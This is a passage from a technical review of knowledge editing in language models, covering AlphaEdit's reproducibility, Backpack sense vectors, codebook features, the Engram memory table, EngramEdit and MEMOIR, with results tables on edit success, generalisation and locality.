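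*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests and then extended them to 10,000 edits. Success means that the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and locality means that it still assigns a higher probability to the old answer on prompts about similar subjects.

| Edits | Llama3-8B, success | Llama3-8B, locality | GPT-J, success | GPT-J, locality |
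|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

The results at 2,000 edits closely match the original paper's, including the loss of about 20 points of locality in Llama3-8B. At 5,000 edits, all four scores are near 50%, the level expected from choosing between the two answers at random. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's later recovery was real. AlphaEdit also barely worked on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. Even where the scores matched, the edited models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the text-generation code, but fixing it did not fully solve the problem.

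Scores for edit success and locality can both look normal in a model that has lost its general ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method had fallen to chance on MMLU, while direct success was still 100% and locality looked unremarkable. General ability therefore needs its own test at regular intervals.

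The editing algorithm causes much of this damage. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that models edited with earlier methods lost nearly all general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided such a collapse through 20,877 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that methods whose sequential edits are equivalent to one large batch preserved general language understanding after 10,000 edits.

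If a network's built-in modules store two facts at separate sites, editing the second fact should not disturb the first. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as they added others. Running the same check on a modular network would show whether edits at one site affect facts stored at another.

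## Editing models built from sense vectors or codebooks

To change what a Backpack predicts after "MacBook", an editor changes the sense vectors of "MacBook", and the formula for the prediction shows which other predictions the edit can affect. With a codebook, the editor first has to work out what each code does by looking at when it is active.

### Why changing a sense vector has a predictable effect

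A Backpack computes a score for every word $w$ that could come next:

$$z_w = \sum_j \sum_\ell \alpha_{\ell i j}\; u_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell.$$

Here $u_w$ is a fixed vector for the word $w$, and the rest is the weighted sum of sense vectors. The probability of $w$ is proportional to $\exp(z_w)$, so the log odds between two words is the difference between their scores.

Adding a vector $\Delta$ to one sense vector changes the score of each word $w$ by $\alpha\, u_w \cdot \Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of that sense at that point in the text. The edit does not change the weights, because they come from a transformer that does not use the sense vectors. Predictions change only if the edited word is in the text. Because the weights are never negative, the log-odds between any two words then shift in the same direction in every context, by an amount proportional to $\alpha$.

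For example, suppose "MacBook" has two senses, one for its maker and one for its product type. The maker sense adds 4 to the score of "Apple", and the product sense adds 3 to the score of "laptop". The edit moves the 4 from "Apple" to "HP". For simplicity, assume that only these three words can come next and that the rest of the sentence adds nothing to their scores.

| Context | Weight of maker sense | Weight of product sense | "Apple" | "HP" | "laptop" |
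|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MacBook is made by | 0.9 | 0.2 | 93% → 3% | 3% → 93% | 5% → 5% |
| She bought a MacBook, her first | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% → 7% | 7% → 11% | 82% → 82% |

The edit multiplies the odds of "HP" over "Apple" by about 1,340 in the first context and 2.2 in the second. The second context isn't about who makes the MacBook, but the edit still affects it because the maker sense has a small weight there. How local the edit is within sentences about the MacBook therefore depends on how sharply the transformer separates the two senses.

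### Where the guarantee stops

The formula guarantees that an edit to "MacBook" will not affect sentences without that word, such as one about the Louvre. No method for ordinary transformers can guarantee this. However, the edit can affect any sentence that contains the word. "Georgia", for example, has the same sense vectors in an article about the country as in one about the US state. If an edit associates the word with Tbilisi, only the weights on those vectors can prevent it from also making Tbilisi more likely in an article about Atlanta.

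The guarantee also limits how far an edit generalises. A sentence that describes the MacBook without naming it contains none of the edited vectors, so the model will continue "Apple's best-known laptop is the" exactly as before.

The weights come from an ordinary transformer, which is as hard to interpret as any other. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that, given enough independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex transformer could use them as arbitrary building blocks. It could then build a prediction of "Apple" from the vectors of other words in the sentence, and editing the vectors for "MacBook" would not remove that prediction.

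A shared network with 46 million parameters generates all 804,112 sense vectors, 16 for each of 50,257 tokens. Storing the vectors separately would take about 620 million parameters. Retraining the network to change one vector would change others too, so an editor has to overwrite the vector after the network has produced it.

### Debiasing, topic control and fact editing

In the 2023 experiments, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns made the stereotypical pronoun more likely, such as "she" for "nurse". They measured bias on prompts like "My CEO said that" by dividing the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so an unbiased model would score 1. Setting sense 10 to zero lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and reducing sense 10 by the best amount for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In a transformer, removing the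 direction that distinguishes "he" and "she" from the profession's embedding lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

This result supports a causal effect of the sense vector on the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that the edit is local. The researchers found sense 10 by inspecting the trained model rather than predicting it from the design. They also did not measure what else the change affected. Sense 10 of "nurse" strongly favours "professional" as well as "She", so removing it probably weakens the association with "professional" too.

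In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) repeated the test in Chinese. Most Chinese words consist of several characters, and the model gives each character its own sense vectors. They removed sense 15 from one character of each profession word. The bias ratio fell from 58.1 to 21.3 for "soldier" and from 23.6 to 9.5 for "police", but only from 4.7 to 3.7 for "teacher". Removing the sense from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other words, and Sun and Hewitt suspect that gender information is spread over several senses. Editing a character also affects every other word that contains it, so the edit is less local than editing a whole word.

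For topic control, Hewitt and colleagues increased the weights of sense vectors that favour words such as "sports", then reduced them as the topic appeared in the text. They compared this with PPLM, a slower method that steers a transformer by adjusting its activations during generation. They used a classifier to check whether each text was on topic, and MAUVE to measure how closely the texts as a whole resembled human writing, with 1 as the best score.

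| Model and strength of control | Texts on topic | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, none | 7.4% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, none | 6.8% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, PPLM, medium | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, PPLM, strong | 37.7% | 0.41 |

At a similar level of control, the Backpack's text deteriorated much less. But the method adjusts senses across the whole vocabulary, so it tests whether sense vectors have the effects expected from the words they promote most. It doesn't test whether one sense vector can change a single behaviour.

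The evidence for fact editing in the 2023 paper is thinner. To tie "MacBook" to HP, they changed each of its sense vectors $c$ to

$$\tilde c = c + s\left(\frac{u_{\text{HP}}}{\phi} - u_{\text{Apple}}\right),$$

where $s$ is larger the more the sense favours "Apple", and $\phi$ corrects for the different lengths of the two word vectors. A sense that has nothing to do with Apple has an $s$ of zero and stays the same. But words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so subtracting $u_{\text{Apple}}$ probably lowers the scores of words like "iPhone" too. That may help the edit propagate, or it may be an unwanted side effect. The paper cannot settle which, because it shows only a few sample texts for this edit and one about a football player's team, with no success rate or locality score.

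### What the design costs

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks in three sizes and compared each with a transformer like the one that computes its weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant.

| Parameters (Backpack / transformer) | Perplexity, Backpack | Perplexity, transformer | BLiMP, Backpack | BLiMP, transformer |
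|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 million | 31.5 | 34.4 | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| 100 / 70 million | 23.5 | 24.5 | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| 170 / 124 million | 20.1 | 20.2 | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The largest Backpack needs 37% more parameters to match the transformer's perplexity, and takes about 1.4 times as long to run. It is better at predicting the last word of passages that require long-range context (37.5% against 34.9%). But as the models get larger, the Backpack's advantage in perplexity almost disappears, and its deficit in grammar grows from 2.2 to 5.6 points. The three sizes tested are too few to extrapolate from, and Hewitt and colleagues call it fundamentally uncertain whether the design will remain competitive in larger models.

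Using fewer senses would make the model easier to inspect, but it makes the model worse at predicting text. In shorter training runs of the middle-sized model, perplexity was 26.0 with 16 senses per word, 29.3 with four and about 38.6 with one.

### Sense finetuning

In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues replaced editing by hand with an automatic method, sense finetuning. For each example, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", it does the following:

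1. Score every sense vector by its weight in the example, minus a multiple of its average weight in general text.
2. Select the highest-scoring vectors, about 10 of the 804,112, and give them their own parameters.
3. Train only these vectors and freeze everything else.

For an example whose next word should be $y$, a training step moves a selected vector in the direction

$$\alpha\left(u_y - \sum_w p(w)\, u_w\right),$$

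where $p(w)$ is the model's current probability for $w$. The vector moves towards the correct word and away from the average of what the model predicts, and it moves further if it has a larger weight.

They compared this method with two others on the same 170-million-parameter Backpack. One trains all the model's parameters, and the other, LoRA, makes a restricted change to selected weight matrices. The table shows the gains in percentage points under their strictest bound, which allows the loss on general text to rise by at most 0.001%.

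| Task | Success before | All parameters | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing "he" and "she" | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Conjugating rare verbs | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Naming a country's capital | 9.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Naming a company's chief executive | 3.1% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Facts about newly prominent people and things | 23.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
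| Average | 29.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The average gain of 4.8 points, compared with 0.3, is impressive, but more than three quarters of it comes from pronouns and verbs. On capitals, the margin over training all parameters is small enough to be due to chance. Sense finetuning works best when the goal is to make the model prefer one word over another wherever the edited word appears, which is the kind of change the formula makes easy.

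The results on the hard negatives support the same conclusion. Under the loosest bound, 0.1%, sense finetuning raised the average loss on them from 24.8 to 27.0, while training all parameters did not raise it. Almost all of the rise came from the stereotype task, where the loss on definitions of the groups increased by 7.2, and the grammar task, where the loss on ordinary sentences with the same nouns and verbs increased by 5.4. Both sets of test sentences use the edited words in contexts where the model's predictions should not have changed. The average rise was 0.4 under the middle bound, 0.01%, and disappeared under the strictest one.

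An edit can also affect words the editor did not mean to change. The tokenizer splits "Nauru" into pieces, and the method stored the country's capital in the vectors of the piece "aur", which may occur in other names.

Hewitt and colleagues did not finetune randomly chosen sense vectors for comparison, so the results do not show how much the choice of site matters. They also did not compare the Backpack with an equally good transformer edited by the best available method. Their experiments with MEMIT suggest that such a comparison could lead to a different conclusion for facts. Under the middle bound, MEMIT improved a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters by 21.0 points on capitals and 21.8 on chief executives when they specified which words named the subject. Without that information, it improved the transformer by only 2.7 and 1.7 points. Sense finetuning, which also lacked that information,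 improved the Backpack by 4.3 and 0.6 points. The transformer is about 40 times larger, so the two models are not directly comparable, but the results show that a model without sense vectors can learn many new facts with only a small increase in general loss.

### Transferring an edit to a larger model

A small Backpack can also serve as an editable attachment to a stronger model. Hewitt and colleagues added the effect of sense finetuning to GPT-J, which is 35 times larger:

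$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w) = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta\big(\log p_{\text{edited}}(w) - \log p_{\text{original}}(w)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the edited and the original Backpack, and $\beta$ is close to 1. Both versions use the same weights, so running both takes only slightly more resources than running one.

| Allowed rise in general loss | GPT-J, all parameters | GPT-J, LoRA | GPT-J plus edited Backpack |
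|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

The Backpack performs best only under the strictest bound, where it has no loss on the hard negatives. The result shows that an edit can be useful outside the model it was made in. The edit does not make GPT-J more modular, because all of GPT-J's old answers are still in its weights.

### Larger Backpacks and later variants

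Few researchers have followed up on Backpacks, and there seem to be no published tests of factual edits in one larger than 170 million parameters. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) built the largest Backpacks so far, around transformers of up to 762 million parameters. They used the Backpacks to transfer a model from English to other languages, which worked better as size increased, and left models with billions of parameters for later work.

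In one ablation, keeping only the sense with the largest weight for each token raised the loss per token in Swahili from 2.98 to 8.77, and results were similar in the other three languages. The model depends on mixing several senses, so someone editing the model who finds the one sense that seems to express a fact may have found only part of what determines the prediction.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, found that converting an existing transformer into a Backpack, which would take less compute than training one from scratch, ruined the model. They tried several ways of converting SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357. It remained high even when they left the original transformer unchanged and trained only the new sense components. They attribute this to the original model using more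 directions in its final activations than a few senses can supply. The 32 most important directions accounted for 84.9% of the variation, and it took 287 to reach 95%. They add that this is not a proof, since sense vectors differ from word to word and could together span more directions.

Their alternative, ACROS, leaves the original model in place and adds a weighted sum of sense vectors, multiplied by a learned gate, to its final activation. This kept perplexity at 25.1. To test control, they strengthened one sense of a word by 20% and measured the probability of substitutes that people had suggested for the word. When they chose the sense using the model's own top predictions, the probability rose in 89.8% of 5,161 cases, compared with 50.6% for a random sense. The random sense serves as the wrong-site control that the Backpack experiments lack. But the average rise was only about 0.1%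 of the original probability. The rest of the prediction also barely changed, which is easy to achieve with such a weak intervention. Because the original model still makes its own prediction, editing a sense can override an old fact but can't remove it.

### How codebook features work

A codebook applies to the network's intermediate activations instead of its words. Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained transformer and insert codebooks, typically of 10,000 codes each, after its attention heads, its feed-forward blocks or both. Each codebook replaces the incoming activation $a$ with the sum of the few codes $c_i$ that are closest to it in cosine similarity,

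$$\frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert c_i \rVert},$$

which depends on direction and not on length. They finetune the whole network to work under this restriction, with an extra loss that keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace.

Restricting an activation to eight codes out of 10,000 limits it to at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for an activation of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision. Each code is either on or off, so a code that is off cannot pass on a weak signal the way a neuron with an activation near zero can.

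### Swapping codes in a network with known states

To check what codes do, Tamkin and colleagues generated data from a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to 10 others with equal probability. They gave a four-layer transformer the sequence of states digit by digit and trained it to predict what came next. In the last three feed-forward layers, they found codes that were active on particular states. On average, 97.1% of a code's activations fell on its state, compared with 70.5% for the best-matching neuron.

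Replacing the active codes with those of another state and running the rest of the network shifted the predictions almost entirely to the successors of the new state. Replacing the code in only one feed-forward layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The state is therefore spread across several layers, and an editor has to change them together.

This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a network that performed much worse than the original transformer. With one code active in each codebook, only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original. Allowing 128 codes at once restored validity to 95.8%, but made it much harder to know which codes to swap. Some states also shared a code, especially in later layers and when they had similar successors, so an intervention on that code could not distinguish between them.

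### Steering language models, and the side effects

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to the attention heads of a 410-million-parameter language model, with eight codes active in each head. They looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some text and picked out those that seemed to follow a topic. While the model generated text, they replaced either one or all eight of the active codes in each relevant head with the topic code. The table shows how often the generated text mentioned the topic.

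| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence the topic, but the scores are a poor measure of how well the steering works. A text counted as being about video games if it contained the word "game", so a football report might have counted too. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only 40 texts per condition. The experiment also had no comparison in which random codes were activated.

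They did not measure side effects, but some are likely because replacing all eight codes discards everything else the head would have passed on. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, the steered texts were grammatical but, as they acknowledge, often incoherent. One story began with a big cake that "wanted to escape and explore the world".

These experiments change which codes are active but leave their contents unchanged. A lasting edit would require rewriting a code vector, and the change would apply wherever that code is active. The edit would stay local only if each code had one meaning, and later work gives reasons to doubt this. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) reports that codes in agents playing the game Crafter were inconsistent, had no guarantee of being unique and did little to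 separate concepts. Making the codebook larger does not solve the problem by itself. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports that a codebook of 50 codes forced several concepts to share a code, while codebooks of 800 or more left many codes underused.

Codebooks also reduce accuracy. The steered model predicted 46.7% of next tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% for the same model without codebooks. That is about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, so adding codebooks reduced accuracy roughly as much as shrinking the network by 60%. Even with a fast search method, the codebook model generated text at about half the normal speed.

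### What each design localises

Sense vectors localise what a word contributes to the next prediction, whereas codes localise an intermediate state of the computation, such as the current position in a sequence or the topic of a text. Codes can represent things that no single word expresses, but their effects are harder to calculate than those of a sense vector because they pass through further nonlinear layers.

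Neither a sense vector nor a code corresponds neatly to a single fact. The fact that Apple makes the MacBook may be spread over several of the 16 sense vectors for "MacBook" and the transformer that weights them. In a codebook model, the same fact could involve codes in many layers, each shared with other facts. The Backpack has an advantage that its developers have not tested. Edits to the vectors of different words cannot overwrite each other, and they can interfere only in texts that contain both words. Thousands of edits in sequence should therefore do less damage than in an ordinary transformer, provided that the editing method changes the vectors of words specific to each fact, such as "Mauritius" and "Nauru", and not those of words that many facts share, such as "capital".

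## Editing models with an explicit memory

Editing a sense vector changes what one word contributes to the prediction. A memory table works similarly for short sequences of words, so an editor could change what a model associates with "Eiffel Tower" without changing what it associates with "tower". If the table holds the model's facts and the rest of the network (the backbone) does the reasoning, an editor could add new facts by changing only the table.

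### How Engram selects and uses an entry

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, does the following at each position in a text:

1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three. If each word is one token, a text ending in "Princess of Wales" gives "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
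3. Apply eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function uses fixed arithmetic to turn a sequence into a row number, and each function has its own table. The tables have far fewer rows than there are possible sequences, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, but they rarely share all eight.
4. Join the 16 retrieved vectors into one vector, $e$, and compute the gate

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

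5. Add $\alpha W_V e$ to the running vector, along with a small contribution from a few earlier positions.

Here $h$ is the current activation, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard length. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, ignoring a learned scaling factor, a cosine similarity of 0.04 between the two vectors gives a gate value of 0.88, while −0.04 gives 0.12. The row numbers depend only on the last few tokens, but the gate can depend on all the text so far. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate value is highest at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

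Unlike Backpacks and codebooks, this design does not seem to reduce performance. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in memory tables attached to two of its 30 layers. They compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that had more experts instead of the tables. The model with tables did better on every standard benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, code and mathematics that they report.

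### What happens when the memory is off

To find out what the memory does, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero in the trained model. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. General disruption would probably have harmed both, so the contrast is good evidence that factual recall depends more on the memory than reading comprehension does.

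The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the backbone never ran without the memory during training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and therefore interpret only the two kinds of task with the clearest results.

*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) shows how misleading the mismatch can be. It measures image quality with FID, a distance from real images, so lower is better. Closing the gate in a trained image model raised FID to 115. But a model trained from scratch with frozen random numbers in the table reached 2.53, almost as good as the 2.43 of a model with a learned table. Most of the damage from closing the gate therefore came from removing a pathway the backbone relied on, rather than from losing what the table had learned. Random entries can be useful because the same sequence always retrieves the same vector, which later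 layers can learn to recognise. The result may not carry over to language models, which have many more facts to store, but the same control would be informative there.

How a tester disables a memory also affects the result. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small networks on about 40,000 invented facts. Some had a memory of 128 small expert networks, selected by a router based on the current activation. With the memory on, these networks recalled 99.8% of the facts. Setting the memory's output to zero reduced this to 33%, while disabling the experts inside the memory reduced it to 2%. A similar network trained without a memory also recalled 99.8%, so the backbone can learn the facts when there is no memory.

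Recall tests can also miss damage to a model's ability to use facts. When Niu deleted a random quarter of the memory's parameters, recall stayed at 99.7%, but accuracy on new questions that combined two facts fell from 81% to 52%.

To distinguish lost knowledge from disruption, a tester could briefly train the backbone with the memory off, using text that contains none of the tested facts. If reading comprehension recovers but factual recall does not, the missing facts were probably in the memory. Replacing the retrieved vectors with their average, or with vectors retrieved for an unrelated sequence, would also help, as in other ablation tests.

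### Entries belong to word sequences

Even if a memory holds most of a model's facts, no entry corresponds to a single fact. The entry for "Eiffel Tower" is the same whether a question is about the tower's city, height or architect. One fact can also involve many entries. In "The employer of Alex", the sequences that end at the name are "of Alex", "employer of Alex" and "The employer of Alex". "Where does Alex work?" contains none of these, so editing their entries does not affect the answer to that question. But "of Alex" also occurs in "the sister of Alex" and in sentences about other people called Alex, so editing its entry can change facts that should stay the same.

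*User as Engram* (2026) reports the same problem with writing facts about individual users into such a memory. The lookup worked only when the wording was almost identical, so the edits often failed on paraphrases and on questions that required several facts.

Hashing also makes different sequences share a row, so a change to that row affects all of them. These collisions may be worth keeping for reasons unrelated to editing. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) found that keeping them was more robust in a small model with limited training data, where they helped prevent overfitting.

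### Spreading one edit over many entries

In *EngramEdit* (October 2026), Cai, Wei and colleagues presented a method that addresses both edits that fail on rewordings and edits that spread where they shouldn't. They tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its memory. The memory retrieves vectors for sequences of two, three and four tokens and averages them with the ordinary vector for the current token before the first layer. It has no gate.

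To change Alex's employer, EngramEdit works as follows:

1. Ask the model for four rewordings of the statement, preferably with different words just before the name.
2. At the last token of the name, add the same vector $\delta$ to the memory's output in all five versions. Freeze the model and train only $\delta$ until the model predicts the new employer. A penalty and an upper limit keep $\delta$ small. The original output plus $\delta$ is the target vector.
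3. Build a table, $A$, with one row for each version and one column for each sequence that ends at the name. An element is 1 if that version contains the sequence and 0 otherwise.
4. Find the changes to the entries that come closest to producing the targets, with a penalty for large changes.

The last step covers a whole batch of edits at once and minimises

$$\lVert AU - B\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2.$$

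Each row of $B$ is the change that one version needs. Each row of $U$ is the change $u_j$ to one entry, and $\lambda_j$ is the penalty on that change. The solution is

$$U = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^\top B,$$

where $\Lambda$ has the penalties on its diagonal. Short and common sequences have higher penalties because they are more likely to occur in unrelated text.

Suppose the batch contains only "The employer of Alex", and all three sequences are rare. With Cai and colleagues' settings, the penalties are 0.41 for "of Alex", 0.11 for "employer of Alex" and 0.06 for the full sequence. Their entries then supply 8%, 31% and 57% of the required change, respectively, about 97% in total. If two facts need opposite changes to an entry they share, the solution is a compromise, and one or both edits may fail.

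EngramEdit stores each change separately under the exact sequence and adds it to whatever the hashed tables return, leaving the tables themselves unchanged. Hash collisions therefore cannot spread an edit to other sequences. As with sense vectors, the edits do not affect a text that contains none of the edited sequences.

### How well the edits work

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to insert. They compared EngramEdit with MoEEdit, which changes a layer's experts, and with two simple ways of finetuning the memory. One trains only the entries that end at the subject's name, and the other trains every entry that the prompt uses. Scores are percentages.

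| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Finetuning all entries in the prompt | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Finetuning the subject's entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| The same, with four rewordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit without rewordings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

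EngramEdit generalises better than simple finetuning mostly because of the rewordings. When finetuning used the same rewordings, the gap shrank from 38 points to 6. Both methods had the same locality, so locality seems to depend mainly on editing only the subject's entries. Removing the penalty for short and common sequences lowered locality by just half a point.

Sequence length has a larger effect. Editing only two-token sequences gave 96.4% generalisation and 84.5% locality, while editing only four-token sequences gave 57.8% and 87.4%. Adding single tokens to the usual three lengths reduced locality to 74.6%. Shorter sequences are more likely to recur in a rewording, but also in unrelated text.

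These scores measure only whether the model ranks the new answer above the old one, and the locality prompts are about other subjects. A question about the Eiffel Tower's height would be a harder test of an edit to its location, because the same entries contribute to the answer to every question about the tower.

The results for locality were less favourable on ZsRE, a set of questions and answers. EngramEdit had the highest success (97.3%) and generalisation (93.7%), but locality fell from 41.6% to 38.3%, while four methods that edit the backbone raised it. Cai and colleagues point out that those methods gained partly by correcting answers that had been wrong. But they also turned fewer unrelated answers from right to wrong (0.6% to 3.0%) than EngramEdit did (5.3%). The two kinds of memory finetuning did so for 5.1% and 9.7%. Confining edits to the memory therefore did not make them more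 local on these questions. The backbone methods may have preserved more right answers partly because they made fewer successful edits.

### Interference between edits

After 5,000 edits on CounterFact, the edit had failed for 48 of the 433 facts that shared an edited sequence with another fact (about 11%), but for only one of the other 4,567. Sharing also explains most of the side effects. After 2,000 edits, the model switched to the wrong answer on 567 of 17,534 unrelated prompts that it had originally got right. In 80% of these cases, the prompt contained sequences that Cai and colleagues had edited only for other facts.

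Rewordings can fail for the opposite reason, which is that they contain none of the sequences edited for their fact. Such rewordings made up about 2% of those held back for testing and accounted for half of all failures to generalise.

Cai and colleagues checked which changes the model was using by disabling some of them after editing. The edits had succeeded on 5,850 of 6,000 prompts. Disabling the changes made for the fact in question, fewer than five on average, reversed 5,228 of these successes. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen changes for other facts, matched for sequence length, reversed none. Most of the remaining 622 successes may not have needed an edit, because the model already preferred the new answer on about a tenth of the prompts before editing.

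This shows that a few identifiable entries carry each edit, but the edit may only override a fact stored in the backbone. Disabling the original entries in the unedited model would test whether the memory held the original fact.

### When an edit reaches two-step answers

Cai and colleagues also tested whether edits changed answers that depend on several facts. On questions that required two, three or four facts, the edited model was right only 9.5%, 2.8% and 5.5% of the time when it had to answer directly. When it could reason in writing first, its accuracy rose to 36.9%, 20.1% and 15.1%, well above that of the other editing methods.

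Writing helps because the memory can look up entries only for names that appear among the recent tokens. To name the city where Alex's employer has its headquarters, the model first has to identify the employer. If it does this without writing the employer's name, the memory cannot look up the entries for that employer.

A memory that the network searches by activation does not have this limitation. Niu tested such a memory in networks with two kinds of backbone. One had 12 different layers, and the other ran the same three layers four times in a loop. Niu trained each kind with and without a memory. The networks with a memory read it three times while processing a question.

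Suppose Anna's teacher is Ben, who lives in Oslo, and the edit changes her teacher to Carl, who lives in Rome. The edit propagates if the network now answers "Rome" when asked where Anna's teacher lives. Niu counted only questions the network had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had changed the direct answer. The table gives the range over five training runs, with the average in brackets.

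| Backbone | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 0–3% (1%) | 71–96% (81%) |
| Three layers in a loop | 4–30% (13%) | 78–92% (86%) |

Niu found that the looped network with memory used the same expert for a fact whether the fact answered the question directly or was needed as a second step. Changing the fact in that expert therefore changes it for both uses. Ordinary networks lacked this kind of reuse when they learned addition twice.

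The comparison between the two looped networks is more informative because both could combine facts, yet edits propagated far more often in the one with a memory. The 12-layer network without a memory never learned to combine facts in new ways, so it had probably memorised the answers to the two-step questions it saw in training. If so, it had no second step through which an edit to one fact could change the answer.

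The memory did not make edits more local, however. On one set of unrelated facts, edits changed 1.5% of the answers in the looped network with memory and none in the networks without one. On another set, limited to facts that the network knew with high confidence, the figure was about 0.1%. Facts that shared the edited expert changed much more often, depending on how similar their activations were to those of the edited fact:

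| Cosine similarity to the edited fact | Facts that changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

When Niu used 13 experts instead of 128, each held about 3,077 facts rather than about 312, and edits changed about 5% of unrelated facts. Propagation fell only from 86% to 78%, so dividing the memory more finely mainly improved locality. Editing less of an expert also improved locality. Editing one row of an expert's weights changed 6% to 30% of the other facts tested in that expert, while editing all 320 rows changed 78% to 92% and did not improve direct success.

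This was a small study of artificial facts with a vocabulary of 2,202 words, and it did not test questions that required more than two facts. The networks in the main comparison differed in parameter count. Niu edited a different kind of site in the networks without a memory, and searched the looped network less thoroughly for a site where edits would propagate. The results therefore show that a memory can make edits propagate, but they do not show that edits cannot propagate in a looped network without a memory.

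### Memories added after training

An engineer can also add a memory to a finished model just to hold edits. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, attached a second weight matrix, initially all zeros, to one feed-forward layer. For a prompt with activation $a$, the layer's output becomes

$$W_0 a + W_m(M \odot a),$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $W_m$ is the new one, and the mask $M$ keeps some elements of $a$ and sets the rest to zero. The strongest activations determine the mask, after a fixed shuffle that keeps edits from concentrating on the same few columns. Each edit changes only the columns of $W_m$ that its mask selects.

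MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. When a new prompt arrives, it selects the stored mask that overlaps most with the prompt's own mask. If the overlap is large enough, the model uses the memory with the stored mask, and otherwise it leaves the memory off. Rewordings of an edited prompt produce similar activations and therefore similar masks, so the model can retrieve the edit even when a rewording shares no word sequence with the original prompt.

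The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE, in per cent. AlphaEdit changes the original weights directly.

| Method and number of edits | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR, 1,000 | 94 | 85 | 100 |
| MEMOIR without matching, 1,000 | 94 | 77 | 68 |
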